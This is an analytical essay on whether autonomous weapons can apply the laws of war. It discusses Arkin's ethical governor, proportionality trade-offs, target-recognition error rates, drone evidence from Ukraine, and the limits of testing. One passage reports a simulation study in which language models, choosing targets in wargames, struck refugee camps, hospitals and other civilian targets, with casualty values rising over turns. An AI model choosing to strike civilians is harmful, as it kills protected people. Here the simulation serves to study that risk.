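At level 2 the governor never tried them, because its search stops at the first weapon whose harm is tolerable. In the prototype's invented weapon data, the bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The Hellfire is only 20% effective, but it can harm civilians only up to 20 feet away. Lawyers could argue about whether the duty to take precautions requires trying a missile that will probably fail. In the prototype, the order in which the governor tries the weapons decides this, and an operator who read only the list of prohibitions would not know that.

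The scenarios show that the program applies its rules as written. The simulation supplied the facts, including that the people at the funeral were fighters and that the vehicle was a taxi. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification a major assumption of their research, and Arkin, Ulam and Wagner admit in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012) that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Neither scenario compares the governor's choices with those of soldiers or military lawyers, or includes an enemy who has learned the rules and exploits them, for example by parking convoys beside cemeteries.

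When Hyman, a technology writer, asked whether the Pentagon would use the design, Arkin replied that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

### The adaptor and the responsibility advisor

Arkin's team also designed one component that restricts the robot after a strike goes wrong and another that instructs its operators before a mission.

The ethical adaptor comes into play when an attack does more harm than the governor forecast. It keeps a running total that the team calls guilt, although they stress that the robot feels nothing. Arkin and colleagues give an example in which a robotic helicopter drops a guided bomb, expecting to harm no civilians. The bomb kills two and badly damages a building. The adaptor adds 1 point for each death, 50 for the unexpected casualties and 25 for the unexpected damage, and multiplies the sum by 0.75 because the mission is of medium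 importance:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

That total exceeds the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them and leaves the helicopter with its missiles and gun. After a second strike kills more civilians than forecast, the total reaches its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still carry out reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor.

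The team says it chose these numbers arbitrarily. The structure matters more, and it has two odd consequences. The multiplier falls to 0.5 on a mission of high importance, so the same deaths and damage add only 38.5 points. And since the robot's assessment adds guilt only when harm exceeds the forecast, deaths that the governor predicted and accepted add nothing, however many there are. The adaptor is a sensible safeguard against wrong forecasts, but it does nothing about limits that are too generous when the forecasts are right.

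*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a responsibility advisor, which requires the operator to accept responsibility for the robot's orders before it leaves. The operator logs in with a military ID and the date of their last training, selects a mission that a commander has already approved, and reads its obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news. The operator then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since the training and types their name to accept responsibility. One operator can stop the robot from firing, but it takes two people to override the governor and let it fire, and the system reports that override to lawyers.

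To test the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user and confirmed that it displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Whether operators who use it obey the law better than those who don't is a more important question, which the team left for later work. The paper also places great responsibility on the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. So Arkin's design still depends on human judgement, most of which people exercise before the mission.

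### Three ways to hit a rocket launcher

An example with invented numbers shows how much of a proportionality decision those people make. Suppose a drone finds an enemy rocket launcher parked near some houses. No prohibition applies, and the drone's orders require it to destroy launchers, so only the proportionality test remains. The drone carries three weapons, and its programmers have ruled out any weapon with less than a 70% chance of success. They also let the program accept one expected civilian death for every ten points of military advantage.

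| Weapon | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths | Advantage 20 (limit 2 deaths) | Advantage 40 (limit 4 deaths) | Advantage 90 (limit 9 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 95% | 8 | Too harmful | Too harmful | Passes |
| Missile | 80% | 3 | Too harmful | Passes | Passes |
| Small munition | 40% | 0.5 | Too weak | Too weak | Too weak |
| **Result** | | | **No strike** | **Missile** | **Bomb** |

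An officer at headquarters rates the launcher at 20 points, and the drone holds fire. A second officer, who expects the launcher to take part in an attack on a supply base, rates it at 40, and the drone fires the missile, which is expected to kill three civilians. A third officer thinks the whole campaign depends on that base and rates the launcher at 90. Both the missile and the bomb now pass, and because the program tries the most effective weapon first, the drone drops the bomb, which is expected to kill eight civilians.

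The verdict changes even though the launcher, the houses, the people in them and the code stay the same each time. That is legitimate, because the law makes the permissible harm depend on the military advantage. But the drone's sensors cannot detect how much the launcher matters to the campaign, so a person supplied that number and the program calculated the verdict from it.

The programmers had already made another judgement when they set the exchange rate. If they had accepted one death for every five points, the first officer's cautious rating of 20 would have permitted the missile strike. They also chose to count expected deaths, which treats a strike that will almost certainly kill three people as equal to one with a 10% chance of killing thirty, though a commander might see them differently.

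One response is to have software calculate the advantage too. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates an officer and an AI system assessing proportionality together. In one run the proportionality score stays slightly positive, but military advantage drops sharply below zero at one point, partly because the model ties it to how much authority the AI system holds. What an army gains by destroying a launcher doesn't depend on who approved the strike, so the model doesn't seem to measure military advantage in the legal sense. Its equations do produce a score, but the score's reliability depends on the values its designers assumed.

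### Can anyone compute what is excessive?

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and one of Arkin's best-known critics, divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it does as little harm to civilians as possible. The hard problem is to decide whether the attack is worth that harm. Sharkey accepts that software can help with the easy problem but doesn't think it can solve the hard one. The governor's design fits this distinction. Its search over weapons and release points addresses the easy problem, but people answered the hard one when they wrote the table of tolerated harm.

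Sharkey adds that there is no agreed scale for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Experts on the laws of war have said that people lack one too. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh civilian lives and military advantage differently.

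Defenders of encoding can reply that if commanders have no agreed scale, they are already making rough judgements, and that writing those judgements down is in some ways better. An army can apply a written judgement consistently, superiors can check it, and a court can later read how many deaths the army was prepared to accept for a given advantage. I think this is a good argument for making commanders state their numbers, but they could do that without letting a weapon act on those numbers.

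Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, objects that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, don't settle in advance whether every act is legal. Legal philosophers call such laws open-textured, meaning that how their words apply is clear in some cases and unsettled in others. Civilians, for example, lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing a rifle at soldiers counts as taking a direct part and baking bread for them doesn't, but lawyers have long argued about the civilian who drives an ammunition truck. A programmer would have to settle that case before knowing where the truck was going or why. Asaro also argues, separately, that the law requires a human judge even where a machine would reach the right answer.

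A related objection is that the governor's logic is simple because most of the difficult legal judgments must be made before it receives its inputs. Its algorithm includes a branch for an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded, in which the robot correctly holds fire and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. But the algorithm contains no method for determining from a drone that a man has surrendered.

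Supporters of encoding have three main replies. One is that commanders already use software to estimate collateral damage, which is true and makes the harm estimates in step 5 look fairly ordinary. But armies have often used these estimates to decide who must approve a strike. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that a strike expected to kill about 30 civilians or more had to go to the defence secretary or the president. Exceeding the limit therefore meant that a more senior person had to consider the strike, whereas in the governor the comparison with the limit is itself the decision.

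Supporters also point out that the rules can be conservative. If the army sets the tolerated harm to zero, nobody has to decide how many civilian deaths a target justifies, and the programmer can treat every doubtful case as forbidden. This seems to me the best reply, because it avoids that judgment rather than claiming that software can make it. It would work reasonably well against ships on the open sea. Near civilians, such a weapon would rarely fire, and commanders under pressure would have good reasons to raise the limit. Some of those reasons would be humanitarian, since a launcher left intact may later be used to hit a town.

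The remaining reply is that people can set the values in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to choose. A commander would deliberate before the mission, write down what the weapon may do and take responsibility for it. This makes it clear whose judgement the program carries out, which is also what Arkin's typed name is meant to do.

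But military advantage changes during a mission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous system may operate where communications are down and act faster than a commander can intervene. Suppose the drone in the example loses its radio link at eleven o'clock, and the army evacuates the supply base at noon. The launcher is now worth 20 points instead of 40, but the drone still has the old value, and at one o'clock it fires a missile that its commander would have forbidden. A directive could tell the drone to stop attacking whenever it loses contact, but much of the military interest in autonomy comes from the ability to keep attacking without a link.

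### From logic to language models

Later researchers have tried to encode more of the law, but have made more modest claims about the result. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a hybrid that uses both data and explicit knowledge. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, examine in more detail the legal tests a targeting system would need and the variables in each. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) adds a formal model with experimental verification.

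The targeting system is still hypothetical, and Zurek and colleagues don't present it as a substitute for commanders. They treat the decision to give a device these tasks as a matter of military judgement. A commander who does so remains responsible for knowing how reliable the device is, predicting roughly how it will behave, and keeping enough control over where and how it operates.

Because language models process ordinary legal language, they might seem better suited than a list of logical conditions to rules that require interpretation. Experiments reported in 2025 give some idea of how they perform, though the models tested are now old and newer ones may do better.

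*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports on a test in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of refusing with an explanation, at 80%. The other 20% may include refusals without an explanation. But the requests were blatant, while real ones might be ambiguous or disguised, and the paper calls the ability fragile. Recognising that someone is asking for a war crime is also much easier than judging whether a particular strike would be one.

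*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what models do when they choose the targets themselves. The study ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each run, six copies of one model played six countries over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military targets, civilian targets and dual-use targets (those that serve both civilians and armed forces).

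| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Civilian strikes were rare even for LLaMA-3.1, at around 1.4% of the 252 actions possible in each run. But the civilian targets on the menu were a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. The menu named each target, so the models had no blurred image to misread.

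Drinkall also gave every civilian and dual-use target a casualty value, based on the average of three historical attacks. The average value of the strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. He warns that these values are rough and better suited to comparisons than predictions. Still, the rise suggests an advantage for hard-coded limits, which stay as people set them however long the fighting lasts.

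Drinkall measured how off-the-shelf models behave and didn't try to build the law into them. A governor with the right prohibitions could have blocked all the civilian strikes, since it only had to match the labels on the menu. It would have helped much less with the dual-use strikes, which were far more common and didn't differ significantly between the models. A power station or a port may be a lawful target, depending on what the army gains by destroying it and what civilians lose, and someone would still have to decide how much civilian loss the governor should allow.

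## Can sensors and software tell a lawful target from a protected person?

A program can apply the laws of war only to the facts it receives. The simulation supplied those facts to Arkin's governor, but on a battlefield they have to come from cameras, radars and recognition software. These tools work best on targets with distinctive signatures, such as radars, warships and incoming missiles. People are much harder to classify, because whether an attacker may lawfully strike someone depends largely on what that person is doing and why.

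### From a sensor reading to a strike

Engineers call the technology automatic target recognition. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by CSIS, an American think tank that interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers, describes three stages. The system detects an object, classifies it as a vehicle, a person or a structure, and tracks it as it moves. Most of the legal danger lies in classification, which leads to a strike in five steps.

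1. *Sensor reading.* A camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers for brightness or heat.
2. *Features.* The software looks for patterns in the grid, such as the outline of a cab or a warm patch where an engine would be. Engineers used to choose these patterns themselves, but a modern neural network works them out from pictures that people have labelled.
3. *Score.* The classifier gives each category a number, for example 0.87 for "army truck" and 0.09 for "civilian lorry".
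4. *Threshold.* The software compares the top score with a minimum that people chose in advance.
5. *Decision.* If the score is high enough, the weapon attacks or asks an operator for permission. If not, it keeps searching.

A confidence score of 0.87 doesn't mean the software is right 87 times out of 100. Its makers can adjust the scores to match past results, but the adjusted scores may be wrong in a place where the trucks look different.

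Some drones do not classify targets at all. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that basic guidance systems follow a patch of contrast in the image, while advanced ones use machine learning to tell types of object apart. A contrast tracker would follow whatever the pilot marked, whether a tank or an ambulance. The advanced systems also have limits. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes AI in drones as a computer that compares camera images with stored examples, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

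### Missed targets and false alarms

Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people, of whom 20 are lawful targets and 980 are protected. Its classifier correctly flags 95% of the lawful targets, which is 19 people, and wrongly flags 2% of the protected people, which is about 20. Even with that low error rate, slightly more than half of the people it flags are protected.

If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the classifier flags about 20 people, of whom 19 are lawful targets and about one is not.

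In general, if *p* is the proportion of lawful targets in the crowd, *s* is the share of them that the classifier finds and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then:

Share of flagged people who are lawful targets = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

An army can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the weapon will then miss more of its targets, as the table shows for the same imaginary crowd. Only a better classifier reduces false alarms without missing more targets.

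| Setting | Lawful targets found (of 20) | Protected people flagged (of 980) | Share of flagged people who are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Medium threshold | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| High threshold | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| Better classifier, medium threshold | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The law affects the choice of threshold but doesn't set one. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on targeting, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't express doubt as a percentage. A commander who knew that only 49% of flagged people were lawful targets could hardly claim to have no doubt. At 95% it is harder to say whether there is too much doubt to attack, and the person who sets the threshold decides.

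As the example shows, an army can't tell from a classifier's error rates alone how often its strikes will be lawful, because that also depends on how many of the people present are lawful targets. With the same 2% false-alarm rate, in a battle where 500 of the 1,000 people are lawful targets, the software would flag about 485 people, and about 98% of them would be lawful targets. In a village of 1,000 with two lawful targets, only about 9% of the people flagged would be. An army that measured the software's record in trench fighting and then used it in the village would greatly overestimate how often its flags were correct, even though the software hadn't changed.

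The same arithmetic applies to a human sentry, so the example doesn't show that software is worse than soldiers. It assumes that the error rates are known, although establishing a rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of trials. It also counts each person once, while a drone may scan the same crowd all day. If the drone checked all 980 protected people ten times and its mistakes were independent, even the 0.1% rate would produce about ten false alarms.

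Designers can take advantage of repeated looks by requiring two matches before a strike. If the mistakes are independent, a 2% false-alarm rate falls to 0.04%, and the weapon still finds about 90% of its targets. But many mistakes have a lasting cause. If a woman's long-handled tool looks like a rifle, it will probably still look like one a second later.

In the example, 20 people are assumed to be lawful targets. The largest omission is how to identify them, which someone has to do in a real crowd.

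### Missiles are easier than people

The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, has a fairly easy recognition problem because fast objects heading for a warship are rarely harmless, and a few measurements settle most cases. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) lists some of the checks the gun's software makes from radar data: whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. Devitt considers the automatic mode safe because only offensive weapons could meet the criteria. That is a little too confident, given that Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles in 2003.

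Ships and vehicles come next in difficulty. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) mentions long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick out particular vessels in a group, and the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software was trained on more than 800,000 images. The number of images doesn't measure the software's accuracy. But tanks and warships at least have shapes that civilian objects seldom share, and they remain military whatever their crews are doing.

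People don't have a signature that shows a sensor whether they are lawful targets. A uniform helps identify soldiers where they wear one, but the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but they may look the same before, during and after.

**Wounded soldiers.** Suppose a thermal camera shows a soldier lying still beside a rifle. He is a lawful target if he is asleep or waiting in ambush, but attacking him is a crime if he is unconscious from a wound. The image may be identical in either case. A drone could watch for blood or laboured breathing, but a soldier might bleed from a cut that hasn't stopped him fighting.

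Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Software could learn common signs of surrender, such as raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped weapon. But a soldier may raise his arms to shield his face from the drone, and a soldier trapped under rubble may want to surrender but be unable to move his arms. Designers could have the weapon hold fire whenever the signs are unclear, which would spare many people. It would also give enemy soldiers an easy way to survive an attack and go on fighting, so commanders would be tempted to demand clearer signs.

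In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with drones and ground robots alone, and that the Russians there had surrendered, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The article notes that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous", and that people steered the robots by remote control in a similar operation in December 2024. The case therefore shows that a robot can be present at a surrender, but not that software can recognise one.

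**Direct participation.** Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* about a girl herding goats in Afghanistan. She circled Scharre's sniper team and used a radio to tell the Taliban where they were. The team didn't shoot her, but Devitt notes that an autonomous weapon might legally have targeted her. A camera could show a child, some goats and perhaps a radio. But her legal status depended on what she said and to whom, and the camera would have shown the same scene if she had been asking her brother about a lost goat.

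Devitt also explains why a correct label isn't enough. Software might class a man as a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. But the organisation treats fighters too, so if he is a civilian, the software is right by luck. One test, which Devitt takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is whether the software would have given a different answer if the man had been a fighter. Here it wouldn't, because it relies on a sign that both groups share. The same test is useful for signs such as "carries a weapon" or "is a man of fighting age".

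### Why recognition fails in the field

Software often performs worse in conditions unlike those in its training data. According to *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), developers commonly split one set of data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The test pictures therefore come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training pictures. A model that scores 99% on summer fields may do much worse in snow. CSIS says that automatic recognition generally performs well in controlled environments but loses precision in real fighting. It lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns among the conditions that cause trouble in Ukraine.

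Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small datasets, so the software can run on cheap chips and be updated quickly. Retraining can help the software adapt to changed conditions, but only after they have changed. When a new type of drone appears, for example, the makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, need about a week to collect enough recordings of its sound.

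Even a large dataset can be biased. If nearly all the armed men in the training pictures are fighters and nearly all the unarmed women are civilians, the software may learn to treat being male as a sign of being a fighter. If the pictures come from a region where only fighters carry rifles, the software may misidentify herders elsewhere who carry rifles to protect their animals. Testing the software on a random sample of the same pictures won't reveal either fault, because the sample contains the same pattern. Developers can collect more balanced pictures and check results separately for men, women, different clothing and different regions, but they have to suspect a bias before they know what to check.

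What the footage shows also matters. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine's Hornet drone had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment, as Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. This training should help the drone find a Russian army truck, but we can infer less from it about how the drone treats a farmer's truck of the same model.

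**Camouflage and deception.** Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. The CSIS study says these decoys confuse both recognition algorithms and human operators, but also reports that AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye. Both can be true at different times, because an enemy who learns which decoys the software detects will build better ones.

An inflatable tank may only waste a missile, but fighters who pass as civilians put real civilians in more danger. Devitt mentions fighters who wear no uniform, hide their weapons or travel with a child. If an army responds by making its software less likely to classify such people as civilians, the software will mistake more civilians for fighters, including many families. Devitt also imagines an enemy feeding false data to a tank crew so that its screen shows civilians in front of a building, where real civilians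 happen to be walking. The crew correctly holds fire, but the false data would have fooled it if the street had been empty.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

Most of the field evidence from the drone war in Ukraine concerns whether a drone can reach a target that a person has already picked. In what Ukrainian troops call last-mile guidance, the pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on, and the software flies the final stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. When the Ukrainian manufacturer The Fourth Law demonstrated this for CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of such guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones.

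According to CSIS, guidance of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled trial, and the drones with and without the software may have flown different missions. They are still believable, since jamming defeats many drones in their last few hundred metres. But a hit means only that the drone struck what the pilot chose. If the pilot mistook a civilian van for an army one, the software would make the drone more likely to kill civilians.

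The makers' other claims also provide little information about mistaken identity. The software in one autonomy kit, ZIR, sorts objects into classes including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. The kit can reportedly lock on from 1 km away, has a precision of about 90 cm, and works against targets moving at up to 64 km/h. Separate classes for civilian vehicles are useful only if the software assigns vehicles to them correctly, and none of these figures measures how often it mistakes a minivan for a military vehicle.

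Soldiers describe AI targeting less favorably than its makers do. CSIS reports that VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h. But a drone pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. He may have used a different product or an older version of VGI-9.

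Earlier failures were more basic. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Developers have had more than two years to correct such faults, so the footage is poor evidence of how current drones perform.

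For Zvook, The Decoder, citing CSIS, reports something closer to an error rate: a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. If this means that 1.6% of its alarms are false, the system is very reliable. If it means that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alarm, most of its alarms could be false, because harmless sounds are so much more common than drones. Either way, a false alarm does little harm, because an alert mainly leads a crew to switch on a radar and look. Uncertain recognition is much better suited to this than to a strike.

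### Who picks the target now?

CSIS found in a March 2025 study that weapons able to find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves were not yet on the battlefield. Kostiuk and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that people still controlled lethal decisions. More recent reports suggest this is changing but differ on how much.

Teslova describes Hornet drones that fly to a designated area, then find and follow targets on their own. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian article based on Business Insider's reporting, instead describes the Hornet as a drone that keeps its lock on a target when the operator loses the signal. It says people still mostly choose the targets. The drone may have both modes. The difference is crucial in law because only the mode in which the drone finds its own targets makes it an autonomous weapon.

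Ukraine has also claimed that target recognition worked in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. It said that some drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes, and that their warheads were set to go off when they detected their targets. Even if the claim is true, it concerns parked warplanes on military airfields, which are among the easiest targets to recognise and the least likely to have civilians nearby.

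A Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a harder case. A small drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that, according to Ukrainian commanders and specialists, operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and its software had then chosen the exact target, probably propane tanks. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* summarises the evidence.

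Ukrainian specialists had examined similar Russian drones and found no antennas for remote control. That alone proves little, because a drone could also fly a fixed route without an antenna. Stronger evidence comes from a small Nvidia computer. The Russians had left its data unencrypted, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was still readable. The specialists said the computer held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising and attacking particular kinds of object, including propane tanks.

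Some of this evidence came from other drones. The Times's reporters saw two that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also says the computers were found in the wreckage of other drones. Nvidia confirmed that it made the photographed hardware, but this doesn't show what the software did. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with such a system. Some later accounts leave out that condition. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview, states in its introduction that the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target.

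Reports also differ on how common such drones are. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) calls the system experimental. But three days before the strike, a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash claimed that Russia was already using autonomous Molniya drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*).

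If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone failed to fly around a building, and recognition probably wasn't the problem. The software was looking for propane tanks, and the petrol station had them. Better software would have steered the drone into the tanks, where the explosion might have killed more people. Whether a petrol station is a lawful target depends on facts such as whether an army is using it, and a propane tank looks the same either way. The people who chose the station and put propane tanks on the target list made the decision that matters most in law.

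### Which errors would better sensors remove?

Better sensors would remove many errors caused by too little information. If an ordinary camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 60 cm at a distance of 1 km, so a standing person is three pixels tall and a rifle is barely visible. With a lens that narrows the view to six degrees, each pixel covers about 5 cm. The person is then more than 30 pixels tall, and software has a fair chance of telling a rifle from a rake. Thermal cameras help at night, and radar helps in fog. Combining several sensors also makes it harder for an inflatable tank to pass as a real one, because it has no hot engine, although the enemy can add a heater to imitate one.

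These are large gains, and some would save civilians. But a sharper picture of a man with a rifle still doesn't show whether he is a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or a soldier on his way to hand the weapon in. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the targets of all others to objects that are military by nature, which fits this difference between objects and people.

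Defenders of the technology can fairly reply that soldiers can't see intentions either. Soldiers infer them from clothes, movements, place and past events, and software could use the same clues. It might combine them better, by linking today's pictures with a week of surveillance and intercepted calls. With enough context, software might have told the girl's radio report from a chat about a goat. Machines could therefore sometimes recognise direct participation or surrender. Many cases are clear, and software will probably handle a growing share of them.

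A soldier or remote operator can often gather new clues as well as read those already available. They can shout a warning, order a man to put down his gun, let him walk away and see where he goes, or call someone who knows the village. A robot could have a loudspeaker and instructions to wait, which would help more than another camera, but a cheap drone in its final dive has no time for any of these steps.

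Training software on the unclear cases is also difficult because each example needs a correct label. Suppose ten military lawyers watch a video of the ammunition-truck driver whose status lawyers dispute. Six say he has lost his protection from attack, and four say he hasn't. A sharper video wouldn't settle their disagreement, since all ten know what he is doing. If the developers use the majority's answer as the label, a classifier that scores 99% on such videos has learned to predict how those lawyers would vote.

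## Can testing show that an autonomous weapon is safe enough?

An army has to decide whether to field a weapon even though lawyers may never agree about some targets, and trials can inform that decision. Trials reveal faults, show roughly how common they are, and help commanders learn where not to use the weapon. Showing that serious errors are very rare is much harder, because it takes an enormous number of trials under conditions that resemble those of a future war.

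### Verification, validation and legal review

Engineers begin by verifying a weapon, which means checking that they built it to its specification. Suppose the specification for the truck-hunting weapon requires it to recognise one model of army truck from 800 metres in daylight, stay inside a set area, and abandon the attack if it loses track of its position. The engineers inspect the code, test each component, and feed the software false signals to see how it responds. The weapon passes if it meets all three requirements, even if the specification is bad.

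Testers then validate the weapon by checking that it does what its users need in realistic conditions. Ordinary soldiers operate it in dust and under jamming, with other vehicles on the road. This can expose a problem that verification could not, which is that the weapon will attack families in trucks of the same model. But the weapon will pass again if the testers bring only army trucks.

Lawyers also review whether the state could lawfully use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon's way of choosing targets is part of the weapon, so the lawyers need the test results, especially the error rates around civilians, whereas in reviewing a rifle they can mostly ignore how soldiers will choose whom to shoot. They might approve the truck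 hunter only for roads that civilians have left. Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings.

The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development of most autonomous weapons and a full one before fielding. At the preliminary review, engineers can still change the design cheaply, but lawyers have little test data to judge.

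### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing with probability *p* each time an army uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out a failure rate if a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening at that rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

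*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure raises the number of trials they need to reach the same conclusion by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean trials, at 20 per working day |
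|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 | nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 470,000 | nearly 60 years |

Live trials can also be expensive. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, put the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile at about $1 million. At that price, 30,000 live shots would cost $30 billion. Testers can avoid most of the expense by flying the sensor and software on an aircraft without releasing a weapon, and small drones cost far less than Tomahawks. But every trial still needs a crew, a range and targets for the sensor to detect.

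Completing 300 trials without a wrongful attack is weaker evidence of a weapon's safety than it seems. A weapon that makes a wrongful attack once in 200 uses, on average, has a 22% chance of making none in 300 trials. If an army used that weapon 10,000 times, it could expect about 50 wrongful attacks.

Testers should also count only the trials in which the failure could have happened. Three hundred strikes on army trucks on a range with no civilian vehicles show that the weapon hits army trucks, but not how often it would attack civilian ones. To measure that, testers need 300 trials with civilian vehicles in view, and somebody has to decide beforehand which attacks would be wrong.

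### When the trials don't resemble the war

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how the army will use the weapon. For example, software might pick the wrong target in 0.1% of attacks in clear weather and 5% of attacks in fog. If a tenth of the trials take place in fog, the overall error rate in the trials will be about 0.6%. In a winter campaign where six attacks in ten take place in fog, the same software will have an error rate of about 3%.

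Testers can examine each condition separately, but this leaves few trials for each. If they spread 300 trials evenly over ten conditions, seeing no failures in one condition rules out only failure rates above about 10% there. Twenty conditions that may each be present or absent, such as snow, smoke, jamming and crowds, can also combine in more than a million ways. Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, argues that war produces situations for which nobody can fully test a weapon, and that even the weapon's designers cannot always predict how it will respond to combinations they never tried.

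Repeating similar trials provides less evidence than running the same number of independent ones. If testers film ten trucks 30 times each, and the software gets a given truck either right every time or wrong every time, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as ten. Ten trials without an error rule out only failure rates above roughly 26%.

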